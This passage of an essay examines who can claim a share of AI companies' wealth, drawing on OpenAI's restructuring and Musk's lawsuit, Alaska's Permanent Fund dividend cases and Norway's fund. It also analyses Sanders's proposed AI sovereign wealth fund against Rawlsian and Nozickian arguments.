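A group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations did more or less that in April 2025, when they petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Six months later Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, on condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information. The memorandum applies only to its two parties, so the attorney general is in Ben's position and the public is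 in Ann's.

The foundation's board comes close to being a distributor in Aquinas's sense, since it controls goods meant for a whole community. But it has no set ratio for dividing them, so the farmer's share is even less definite than that of the woman applying for a council flat. The farmer also can't ask a judge to make the board decide again, as the applicant can with the council. Grotius would call the farmer's right imperfect because no court will hear her. But the attorney general can go to court to enforce the board's duty, so the farmer's position is more like that of a child whose guardian must sue for her.

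The attorneys general of Delaware and California ought to have no competing loyalties as guardians, but they do have some. Voters in their own states elect them, and the farmer votes in neither state. Bonta signed the memorandum on behalf of the people of California, and it opens with the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state. OpenAI must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to move either headquarters elsewhere, and also before the foundation gives up control of the company. The notice gives him time to go to court, but not a veto.

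### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had donated $38 million to OpenAI, tried to enforce the mission himself. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its co-founder Greg Brockman for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and order payment of well over $100 billion.

A donor who makes an outright gift to a charity traditionally has no more right than anyone else to supervise the charity, but a donor who gave on conditions may have that right. Musk was in effect claiming that OpenAI had promised him it would benefit everybody else. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations came with no conditions, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

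The jury did not reach that question because it found that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors decided this in about two hours on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland. Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, and they found that he knew about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, more than three years before he filed (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). Musk had testified that he understood the full change only in 2023. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. An antitrust claim about how OpenAI and Microsoft raised money was still open, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

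The jurors answered only the questions about time limits and never reached Musk's allegations, so OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, overstated their decision when he told the Daily Journal that they had found Musk's account to be "stories, not facts". *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, concludes more carefully that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold a non-profit to its purpose. Musk, a donor with $38 million at stake and more money than anyone else in the world, could not get a ruling on whether OpenAI had kept to its mission.

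California gives its attorney general, Bonta, ten years to sue over charitable assets, so the time limit that defeated Musk's suit doesn't apply to him. If he sued, he would have to explain why he was challenging a deal he had agreed not to oppose, most plausibly by showing that OpenAI had misled him.

### What the foundation has paid

When the restructuring closed, Taylor announced that the foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which means protecting society against the risks of AI. He set no deadline. In March 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) promised at least $1 billion over the following year and added jobs and community programmes to the list. At $1 billion a year, the foundation would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion.

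Grants came to about $41 million in 2025. In the eight months to early December 2026, the foundation approved $1 billion and paid out several hundred million of it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tax filing. It quickly approved what Taylor promised in March, but $1 billion is only 0.6% of its assets. American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation doesn't count as one. Neither attorney general's terms set a minimum. The foundation can point out that nearly all its wealth is in shares of an unlisted company, and that selling them early would mean giving up any later growth.

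Its largest grant by September was $100 million to the Common Health Coalition, which helps people get treatment for hepatitis C, according to Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales*. Mahajan and Trefethen explain in *Public Data for Health* (2026) that more than $125 million is going to scientific datasets that researchers anywhere may be able to use. Another $50 million went to 163 community organisations, all in the United States (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Funding an arts group in Ohio is consistent with a duty to benefit humanity, but the farmer might reasonably ask when she will benefit too.

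If OpenAI's foundation could sell everything it owned at the end of 2025 and divide the money equally among 8.3 billion people, each would get a single payment of about $20. A cure for a common disease would be worth far more than that to most of them. With so many beneficiaries, the directors have good reason to pay for things that everyone can use, but no individual has a definite share to demand. A laboratory with a signed grant agreement, by contrast, can generally hold the foundation to its terms.

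### Public benefit corporations and their shareholders

Anthropic has no parent charity that owns its profits. Like OpenAI Group, it is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. A charity's directors have no shareholders to weigh against the public, so their duty is stricter.

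Under the statute, directors owe no duty to a person merely because she has an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders who hold at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, may sue over how the directors balanced competing interests. In a company listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

At the early December price of about $120 a share, anyone with roughly 16,600 Anthropic shares could sue. OpenAI Group is still private, so suing requires a 2% stake, which would be worth $25 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking. The foundation and Microsoft each hold far more than that, but most other shareholders would have to combine their stakes. The foundation has little need to sue because it can dismiss the directors.

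A charity could buy $2 million of Anthropic shares and sue on humanity's behalf, but it would probably lose. Delaware judges must accept a decision made by informed directors with no personal interest in it, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. Directors who gave 1% of profits to poor countries when they could have given 5% would presumably meet that test. Even if the charity won, the court would probably order the directors to weigh the competing interests again.

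## Alaska's oil dividend and what residents can demand

Alaska has paid hundreds of thousands of residents an equal share of its oil money every year since 1982. The 2026 dividend was $1,200, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). Advocates of AI dividends often cite this record, with good reason. But when the state decided to pay about half of what its own formula required, the residents who objected went to court and lost.

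### State-owned oil and the Permanent Fund

In 1967 drillers discovered large oil reserves on state-owned land at Prudhoe Bay. Alaska's whole budget in 1969 was $124 million. In the 1981 fiscal year the state received $3.7 billion from oil, or about $13,600 for every adult, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zobel v. Williams* (1982).

The oil would eventually run out, so in 1976 voters amended the state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. It is a sovereign wealth fund, a pool of investments that a state owns on behalf of its public. At least 25% of the state's royalties, rents and certain other mineral income must go into it. The state may spend what the investments earn, but it can't spend the principal, the money deposited, without another constitutional amendment. According to the Alaska Supreme Court's decision in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), Jay Hammond,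 the governor who proposed the fund, argued that income from non-renewable resources belonged to future Alaskans as well as to living ones.

The fund is now worth $91.9 billion. In its latest financial year it sent the state $3.8 billion, about two thirds of the revenue the legislature can spend as it likes (Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026)).

### From a formula to a yearly bargain

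State law sets out a formula for the dividend. The corporation that manages the fund adds up its net income over the last five financial years, takes 21% of the total, and transfers half of that to a dividend account. The revenue department divides the account by the number of eligible residents:

dividend = 0.5 × 0.21 × five-year income ÷ eligible residents

The formula set the 2016 transfer at about $1.36 billion, which implies that the fund had earned about $13 billion over five years. The full transfer would have paid roughly $2,100 to each of the 638,000 people who received a dividend that year. But oil prices had crashed, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. The state has not followed the formula since, although it is still law.

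The amounts below up to 2024 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*.

| Year | Payment per person | How the state arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | The formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | The formula, cut by the governor's veto |
| 2020 | $992 | The yearly budget |
| 2022 | $3,284 | The yearly budget |
| 2024 | $1,702 | A quarter of the fund's transfer to the state, plus $298 of surplus oil revenue |
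| 2025 | $1,000 | The yearly budget |
| 2026 | $1,200 | The yearly budget, including $200 of energy relief |

*Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund* (Bohrer, 2025) reports that the formula would have produced a dividend of about $3,800 in 2025. Legislators widely consider that unaffordable. Since 2018 they have also used the fund's earnings to help balance the budget, so a larger dividend means spending less on schools, drawing on savings or raising taxes.

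The 2026 negotiations went much the same way. A House committee proposed a dividend of about $3,800, which would have used nearly half the money in the state's main savings account. The full House cut this to about $1,500 (KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026)). Senate leaders wanted $1,000, and one of them, Bert Stedman, said he would rather repair schools that were falling apart. The final deal was $1,000 plus the energy relief.

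Economists quoted in KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026) compare a cut in the dividend to a regressive tax, which takes a larger share of income from people who earn less. The formula would pay $3,800, and the $2,800 difference between that and a $1,000 dividend is 14% of income for someone living on $20,000 a year and 1.4% for someone on $200,000. Bohrer interviewed Allyssa Canoy, a mother of two in Fairbanks, whose family received $3,000 from three dividends and spent $2,600 of it on a delivery of heating fuel. Under the formula, the family would have received about $11,400.

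### Zobel v. Williams and the reward for staying

The first dividend law, passed in 1980, gave each adult $50 for every year of residence since 1959, when Alaska became a state. Someone who had lived there throughout would have received $1,050, and a one-year resident $50. The Zobels, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, argued that the difference violated the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws.

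The state said the rising payments would encourage people to settle in Alaska and stay, and would lead to more careful management of the fund. If residents expected to share the income equally with a much larger population in twenty years, they would press for high returns now, which would mean riskier investments and faster drilling. A payment that grew with each year of residence would give them a reason to be patient. The state also wanted to reward residents for their "tangible and intangible" contributions over the years.

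The Supreme Court found that the law failed its most lenient test, which requires only that a distinction rationally further a legitimate purpose. Paying people in 1980 for having lived in Alaska in 1965 could not affect whether they had stayed, or how carefully anyone would manage the fund in the future. The Court added that the law offered the least to newcomers, who seemed the most likely to leave.

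Only the aim of rewarding past contributions could explain the payments for earlier years, and the Court held that this was not a legitimate purpose. It reasoned that if a state could set a cash payment by length of residence, it might do the same with university fees, civil service jobs or taxes, and could then divide its citizens into a growing number of permanent classes. The Court also quoted a state legislator who pointed out that newcomers had helped build the pipeline that made the dividend possible.

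Eight of the nine justices voted against the law, but they disagreed about what was wrong with it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought a state could properly reward past contributions, for instance by paying people according to their years of volunteer work. She objected to Alaska's scheme because it gave newcomers a lesser citizenship than earlier residents. William Rehnquist, the lone dissenter, thought the law was ordinary economic policy and saw nothing irrational in recognising the unusual costs and hardships that early residents had borne.

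O'Connor's criticism of the majority seems right. Cities give medals and pensions for past service, and the Court didn't explain why rewarding it becomes improper when the reward is a dividend. Justice William Brennan, who joined the majority, made a better argument in a separate opinion. He accepted that a state may sometimes reward public service, but said that length of residence has only a tenuous connection with it. An engineer who arrived in 1975 and helped build the pipeline might have done more for Alaska than a man who had lived there since 1959.

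Three years later the U.S. Supreme Court used the same reasoning to strike down a New Mexico tax exemption that favoured Vietnam veterans who had settled there before May 1976.

An American AI dividend that paid people for their supposed contributions would face Brennan's objection. Suppose a state paid residents more for each year they had lived there since the web began, on the theory that they had written more of the text companies used to build their models. Years of residence would be a very poor measure of that contribution. Equal payments would avoid the problem because the state wouldn't have to measure what anyone contributed. In Aquinas's terms, *Zobel* restricts only the proportions in which a government may distribute shared wealth, so the government would still owe an author the fee in her contract.

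The ruling protects only people who have become residents. Alaska now requires a full calendar year of residence and an intention to stay, so a Texan can qualify only by moving there. The Kenyan farmer would first need permission to enter the United States.

### Wielechowski v. State and the missing appropriation

After Walker's veto in 2016, state senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued to recover the rest of the dividend. They argued that the formula itself transferred the money, so the legislature didn't have to approve the transfer each year and the governor had nothing to veto.

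Alaska's constitution made this hard to argue because it forbids dedicating revenue to a special purpose in advance. Its framers considered such dedications "a fiscal evil". They wanted each year's legislature and governor to weigh every programme against the others, and earmarked money would escape that comparison. The 1976 amendment made an exception for the Permanent Fund, but the two sides disagreed about what the exception covered.

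The amendment puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral income into the fund. It sends the fund's earnings to the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law". Wielechowski read this phrase as permission to dedicate the earnings to dividends by statute. He could point to a 1976 legislative report saying the purpose was to give future legislatures "maximum flexibility" in using the earnings, including for a dividend.

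The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed. The constitution exempts dedications "as provided in" the amendment, and the only dedication the amendment provides for is the payment of mineral income into the fund. The amendment's words about earnings let the legislature keep that money in a separate account until it decides how to use it. The court also found almost no sign that legislators or voters in 1976 thought they were allowing future dedications of the earnings. The judges would have expected some public debate about so large a change to the budget.

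The formula therefore sets the amount to be transferred, but the money can't leave the account until the legislature appropriates it, and the governor may reduce an appropriation. The legislature could have overridden Walker with the votes of three quarters of its members, but it met that July without voting on an override. The court wrote that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs."

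Residents had some reason to expect more, because the state had followed the formula for over three decades and the same court had described the transfers as automatic in 1994. The court now said that nobody had asked it to decide that point in 1994, and that the legislature had approved a transfer every year since 1982. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* reports the losing side's complaint that governors and legislators could now ignore a law that requires them to pay. The complaint is fair, since the formula stays in the statute while officials disregard it. But it gives residents a reason to demand a law that matches what the state does, and the legislature could meet that demand by repealing the formula.

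### Fair treatment and a right to be paid

Alaskans have a right to fair treatment in whatever the state distributes, the right the Zobels defended. They have no enforceable right to a distribution, although Wielechowski wanted the courts to recognise a right to receive a definite amount.

Suppose the legislature has $600 million that it could pay to 600,000 residents. If it gives $1,200 to people who came before 1990 and less to everyone else, the newcomers can sue. If it gives everyone $500 and spends the other half on schools, or pays residents nothing, nobody can sue, because it has treated them all alike.

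Even the Zobels' victory did not guarantee them any money, because the 1980 law voided the whole dividend scheme if a court struck down one part of it. The legislature chose to pass a replacement that paid $1,000 to everyone who had lived in the state for six months, and the first cheques went out on 14 June 1982, the day of the Supreme Court's decision (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*).

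Once the legislature has appropriated the money and the state has announced the amount, an eligible resident can demand that sum. Since September 2026, people whose criminal convictions a court has overturned have also been able to ask the state to review the dividends they missed in earlier years. Before the budget passes, an Alaskan is much like an Nvidia shareholder before the board declares a dividend, except that the shareholder can sell her shares, while an Alaskan who moves away gives up future dividends and gets nothing for them.

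A legislature could give residents the stronger right by asking voters to put it in the constitution. In Alaska, an amendment needs the support of two thirds of both houses as well as the voters' approval. In January 2026 the governor, Mike Dunleavy, proposed an amendment that would split the fund's yearly transfer equally between dividends and public services, and cap the transfer at 5% of the fund's value. It would have paid residents about $3,200 each, according to KTOO's *Dunleavy introduces sales tax, new dividend formula and other pieces* (2026). The next governor, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, also wants to amend the constitution's rules for the fund. Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*, urges him to protect the dividend in the constitution too.

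Walker, who ran for governor again this year, proposed ending the dividend with a final payment of $10,000 (Stone (2026), in *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*). That equals ten years of dividends at the 2025 rate, but less than three years at the rate the formula would have given. After *Wielechowski*, the formula would not entitle residents even to that amount.

### Norway's fund and the ownership of the oil

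Norway also saves its oil money, but it doesn't pay a personal dividend. Its fund, set up in 1990, holds more than $2 trillion, which Prospect calculates as over $390,000 per citizen. Alaska's comes to about $124,000 per resident. The Norwegian fund supports the state budget, which funds a generous welfare state. A Norwegian can't demand any of the $390,000 in cash. She may have a legal right to a hospital bed or a pension, but that right comes from health care and pension laws, and she would have it even if the fund were empty.

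Alaska has moved partway towards this arrangement. The 2025 dividend cost a little over $600 million, about a sixth of what the fund sent the state that financial year, and most of the rest paid for public services. Gary Stevens, the state senate president, calls those services a dividend too, because without the fund's money residents would probably face an income or sales tax.

Services can do more for people in need than an equal payment does. But residents can see at once when a cheque shrinks, whereas few would notice a school repair that never happened. The dividend's early supporters counted on this because they wanted every Alaskan to have a personal interest in protecting the fund.

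In both places the government could choose between cheques and services because the oil was public property before anyone sold it. Hammond's first draft of the 1976 amendment would have put part of Alaska's taxes on oil production into the fund, but the final version left those taxes out and relied mainly on royalties, rents and other payments Alaska receives for letting companies take its oil. The companies that pump the oil keep what they earn after paying the state. The fund owns shares in companies, but it bought them with public money.

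AI companies are different because their profits and shares belong to private owners, such as the shareholders of Nvidia and Anthropic, rather than the public. A government that wanted to pay an AI dividend would first have to tax the companies, buy shares in them or require them to hand shares over, as a bill for an American AI fund would do. Alaska's experience is a good guide to what citizens could demand once the public owned shares in AI companies, but it doesn't justify making the present owners give them up.

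## A public stake in American AI companies

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants the US government to own half of every large American AI company and share the returns with the public. He introduced his American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. Those companies already have owners, so Sanders first has to show why the owners should give anything up. If Congress passed the bill, each company would owe an exact number of shares, but it is much less clear what an American could demand from the fund.

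### Half of every company

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, covers any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. It counts four kinds of business as AI: running AI data centres, making the chips and computers for them, developing or selling models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and making advanced robots.

The $200 million threshold is low for a proposal that Sanders's office says targets the biggest AI companies. Anthropic took in almost that much every day in its third quarter. A firm that makes network switches for data centres, or robots for warehouses, could also qualify. The threshold is based on receipts rather than profit, so it would include companies that still lose money, as Reason (2026) points out.

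A covered company would pay a one-time tax in new shares. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would have to create another 100 million and give them to the Treasury, which would then own half of the company. The company would pay no cash and its shareholders would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to issue the same number to the Treasury. A company that handed over too few shares would owe 60% instead of 50%.

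The bill would also give companies such as Microsoft and Amazon 90 days to split off their AI businesses, so that the public would own half of those businesses and none of the rest. After that, an AI company could not share a director with any organisation that isn't an AI company, so almost every OpenAI director would have to leave the board of either the company or its foundation. A business outside AI also could not hold an AI company. Read literally, this rule would make Amazon's retail business give up its 14.6% stake in Anthropic.

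### What the fund would be worth to each resident

The fund would hold about $7 trillion at June's share prices, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. That figure implies that the covered businesses were worth $14 trillion. Half of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI would be worth about $3.1 trillion at early December values. The rest would depend mainly on the value of the AI businesses inside companies like Alphabet and Microsoft, which the market has never priced separately.

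The bill sets the yearly payout at 5% of the fund's average month-end value, minus running costs. The figures below ignore those costs and assume 342 million residents.

| Value of the fund | Holding per resident | Total payout | Payout per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 trillion all year | $20,500 | $350 billion | $1,020 |
| $7 trillion, halving midway through the year | $10,200 at the end of the year | $262 billion | $770 |
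| $3.5 trillion all year | $10,200 | $175 billion | $510 |

If AI companies lost value, the fund would take half the loss because it would own half the shares, and the payout would soon fall in proportion. Sanders's office also claims that "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government", but this is true only in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing company.

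The source of the cash is also unclear. The fund would receive whatever dividends the companies paid, but Nvidia's annual dividends are only about 0.7% of its market value. At that rate the fund would collect $50 billion a year, or just under $150 per resident. For the fund to receive its $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in all, because their other shareholders would receive the same amount as the fund. That total is more than two and a half times what Nvidia would earn in a year at its latest pace.

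The fund could sell shares instead. The bill provides that no payout shall *require* a sale, which seems to leave the choice to the fund's managers. But if the fund sold shares every year, it would gradually lose the control over AI companies that Sanders wants it to have.

### The public's votes

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would nominate its seven members from lists supplied by the leaders of the two houses of Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. At most four could belong to the same party. Members could not own shares in AI companies, and they could not work for one for five years after leaving the commission.

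With half the votes, the commission could block anything that needs a majority, but couldn't pass a motion that every other shareholder opposed. In practice many shareholders don't vote, so the commission would usually get its way. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but not a high return. Its representatives on company boards could put these goals ahead of profit and couldn't be sued for it. Doing so might reduce the dividend.

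Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. The bill may make that harder than he intends, because it forbids the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. Voting to slow both OpenAI and Anthropic could break that rule, and slowing only one would mostly help the other.

### Prospects in Congress and public opinion

The bill has one sponsor and went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, according to BillTrack50 (2026). It was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses from January, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders will have to introduce this one again. Neither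 majority is near the two thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

Most Americans think AI firms should hand over half their stock, according to *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026). This doesn't show whether they would accept the break-up of Microsoft, or whether they would want the money paid out as cheques or spent on hospitals. Public support also doesn't oblige companies to hand over the stock, though voters can elect legislators who will create that obligation. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate in November.

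### Other ways to give the public a share

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed its own fund, which would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and citizens would receive the returns directly. The proposal doesn't specify who would pay for the fund. The Decoder notes that OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out how to finance it.

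President Trump prefers deals, and the stakes he discussed would be voluntary. On 5 June he described a government stake in AI firms as "a partnership with the American public" and promised to look into it, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion. That is about $175 per US resident, and an annual payout of 5% would give each person less than $9 a year.

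The Trump administration has already completed or announced stakes in 41 companies. By February it had committed about $10 billion for such stakes, mostly for a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Any returns would go to the government, and citizens have no share in them.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that if AI permanently reduces the demand for human work, many people will need long-term income support. He says governments could pay for it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, and mentions universal capital accounts as another possibility. Sanders's bill cites Anthropic as a supporter of an AI wealth fund, which overstates what the company had said. Anthropic had listed such funds among ideas for a future with dramatic job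 losses, and added that the ideas weren't necessarily its own positions.

In October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares as a gift to a fund for the public good, worth about $54 billion in late November, according to CNA's *Musk pledges two SpaceX shares for every American child*. Its stockholders have to approve the transfer, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline (Diamandis, 2026, *You’re Going to Own a Piece of AI*). The company did not say whether Americans would receive the shares directly (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026, *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans*).

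Musk has been more specific. SpaceX, which owns his AI company xAI, will put one share into every active Trump Account, a government-backed investment account for Americans under 18. Musk will add one of his own next June. The two shares were worth $255 on the day of the announcement.

| Proposal | Who gives | Who holds the assets | Who receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Shareholders of AI companies, by law | A federal commission | The public, through payments and services that Congress chooses |
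| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Undecided | A public fund | Every citizen |
| Trump's stakes | Companies that agree to a deal | The federal government | The government |
| Amodei's income support | Companies or investors, through taxes | Nobody, or each person with a capital account | Workers without enough income, or everyone |
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic's shareholders, if they approve | The fund | Whomever the fund chooses |
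| Musk's gift | SpaceX and Musk | Each child | Children with a Trump Account |

The British government launched a £500 million venture fund this year to invest in AI start-ups, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). A government that buys shares at the market price owes the seller nothing more and avoids the objections to taking property. But £500 million is only about £7 per resident, and taxpayers have to provide the money up front.

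### Humanity's knowledge and Americans' dividends

Sanders justifies taking half by arguing that the public already has a right to this wealth. The bill's findings describe AI as "a public resource" whose value comes from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations. They also state that a few oligarchs have "essentially stolen" the creative work of hundreds of millions of people.

Those two findings imply different creditors. If the companies stole people's work, they owe restitution to those people alone, but the bill does not distinguish authors from everyone else. If AI is instead a common stock of knowledge, equal shares make sense, but the stock belongs to the people whose knowledge went into it. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an op-ed announcing the bill, Sanders wrote that the wealth "must benefit humanity".

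A $7 trillion fund divided among all 8.3 billion people would hold about $840 for each, and a 5% payout would come to $42 a year. The bill reserves the money for Americans, who are about 4% of humanity, so each gets roughly 24 times that amount and the Kenyan farmer gets nothing. It allows spending only on payments to "the American people" and on living standards in the United States, so a future Congress would have to change the law to send any of the money abroad.

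Some of the money would come from people this justification is supposed to favour. The OpenAI Foundation, which must serve all of humanity, would have its stake in the company fall from 26% to 13%. The shares that Anthropic's founders have pledged to charity would also lose half their value, as would the Nvidia shares held by Norway's oil fund, which Sanders cites as a model.

Sanders could answer that Congress has authority only over American companies, and that other countries are free to tax their own. Malaysia may try. Its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has asked two ministries to study an AI wealth fund, with Sanders's proposal as one of the models, according to Anews' *Malaysia considers AI wealth fund to share economic gains with citizens* (2026). But Malaysia has no company like Nvidia to tax, and its bargaining power is over foreign companies that want to build there. Anwar's example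 was a $15 billion investment by Google, which would in return put $146 million into local water infrastructure and train 1,000 young people. If every country shared only the AI wealth within its borders, nearly all of it would stay in the United States and a few other places, even though people around the world contributed the knowledge used to build AI.

A better answer is that the bill offers the rest of the world protection instead of money, because a commission that made AI safer would benefit the farmer too. But she would have no vote in choosing the commissioners and no share in the fund, so this protection doesn't explain why the cash should go only to Americans.

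### A claim based on shared institutions

Sanders would have a better argument for paying Americans if he based it on the institutions Americans share. Rawls held that principles of justice apply first to a society's "basic structure", by which he meant its main institutions, such as its constitution, courts and system of property. These institutions shape everyone's prospects from birth, and people can't easily opt out of them. Rawls argued that inequalities in income and wealth are just only if they benefit the worst-off members of society as much as possible.

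Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, extended this view in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He argues that the basic structure now consists partly of technology. When courts use software to decide on bail, or welfare offices use it to decide on benefits, the software helps determine what citizens get from their institutions. It must therefore meet the same standards as those institutions. Citizens can demand a public justification for it and equal protection of their rights, and it should promote fair outcomes, especially for the worst off.

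Gabriel's argument is about how institutions use AI, so applying it to Nvidia's profits requires a further step. A Rawlsian could argue that AI companies make their money under American property, patent and corporate law, which is part of the basic structure whether or not public institutions use AI. If these laws let a few people collect most of the gains from AI while many others lose their livelihoods, the people who lose can object that nobody could justify such laws to them. On this view, legislators then have a duty to change the laws.

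This ground fits the recipients much better. American legislators must justify American law to the people who live under it, regardless of what those people wrote on the internet. This ground also gives some support to sharing ownership, not just income. Rawls thought a welfare state that let a small class control the economy was unjust even if it paid generous benefits. He favoured either a "property-owning democracy", where many people hold productive assets themselves, or a liberal form of socialism. Sanders's fund falls between the two, because the public would own the shares but no individual could sell one.

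It doesn't explain why the levy should fall on AI companies alone. An oil company or a supermarket chain also makes its profits under American law. A Rawlsian would need to show that AI makes the worst-off people worse off in a way that other industries don't, most obviously through lost jobs. In August the Congressional Research Service reported no evidence yet of widespread disruption to the labour market from AI. If that changes, the Rawlsian case for a levy on AI will become much stronger, and so will Amodei's case for income support. Neither case leads to the figure of 50%, and both favour larger payments to poor people over equal payments to everyone.

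### Taking what people already own

Nozick would object that the shareholders bought their shares from people who were entitled to sell them, and that calling AI a public resource doesn't change that. The form of Sanders's bill tends to support this objection. It proposes a tax, which a government levies on wealth that belongs to someone else, whereas Alaska charges oil companies a royalty because the state owns the oil.

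The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but not for money it collects in tax. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill as unconstitutional. They could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the government must compensate raisin growers when it makes them set aside part of their crop for it, which in one year had been 47%. The government could reply that the bill imposes an excise tax on AI activity, and that nobody owned the new shares before the company created them. Even so, existing shareholders would lose half their stake.

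Most residents would still gain on paper. Someone with $10,000 in an S&P 500 index fund has a little over $4,000 in large companies with significant AI business, and would lose at most about half of that $4,000. Her notional share of the new fund would be $20,500, so she would lose overall only if she owned more than about $41,000 of affected shares. This weakens the complaint that the levy would rob ordinary savers, though she could have sold her old shares whenever she liked and can never sell her part of the fund. It doesn't answer Nozick, who denied that a gain to many people justifies taking from a few.

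### Investment in new companies

American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* predicts that the tax would reach well beyond the leading firms and harm consumers. The tax's treatment of start-ups gives some reason to agree. A start-up with $199 million in receipts would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its shares. Founders would therefore have good reason to keep receipts just below the threshold. If the company crossed it, an investor who had hoped to make ten times her money would make only five times.

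Raising money would also cost more for companies that had already paid. Suppose a company worth $200 billion, with half its shares in the fund, sells $10 billion of new shares to investors. It must give the Treasury the same number of shares. The company is now worth $210 billion, of which the fund owns $105 billion and the new investors own $10 billion. That leaves $95 billion for the old private shareholders, who had $100 billion before, so they have in effect paid $5 billion in tax on $10 billion of new capital. Borrowing would avoid that tax, so the bill would encourage an industry with very uncertain profits to borrow more.

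Sanders has two replies. Paying in shares doesn't use a company's cash, so a company that loses money could pay without cutting its research. He also wants AI to develop more slowly, so somewhat less investment is part of the aim. The second reply is consistent, but it undercuts the promise that the fund might grow large enough to pay for everyone's health care and housing. A levy on profits would avoid the sudden jump at $200 million.

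### Political control and the government as referee

Critics of both Sanders and Trump fear what a government could do with its shares. The Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* quotes a letter from a coalition that opposes federal stakes, which warns of "partisan, moral, or philosophical agendas in the marketplace". Recent events make the fear reasonable. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied the board directly, even though the government owned no stake in Nvidia at the time.

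That episode supports both sides. A president with half the votes could have done more than lobby. But presidents already have influence over these companies, and they use it without rules. Under the bill, the commission would have to publish all its votes at least quarterly, and the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. Trump's current portfolio has no comparable safeguards. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, described it to CBS News as "completely improvised".

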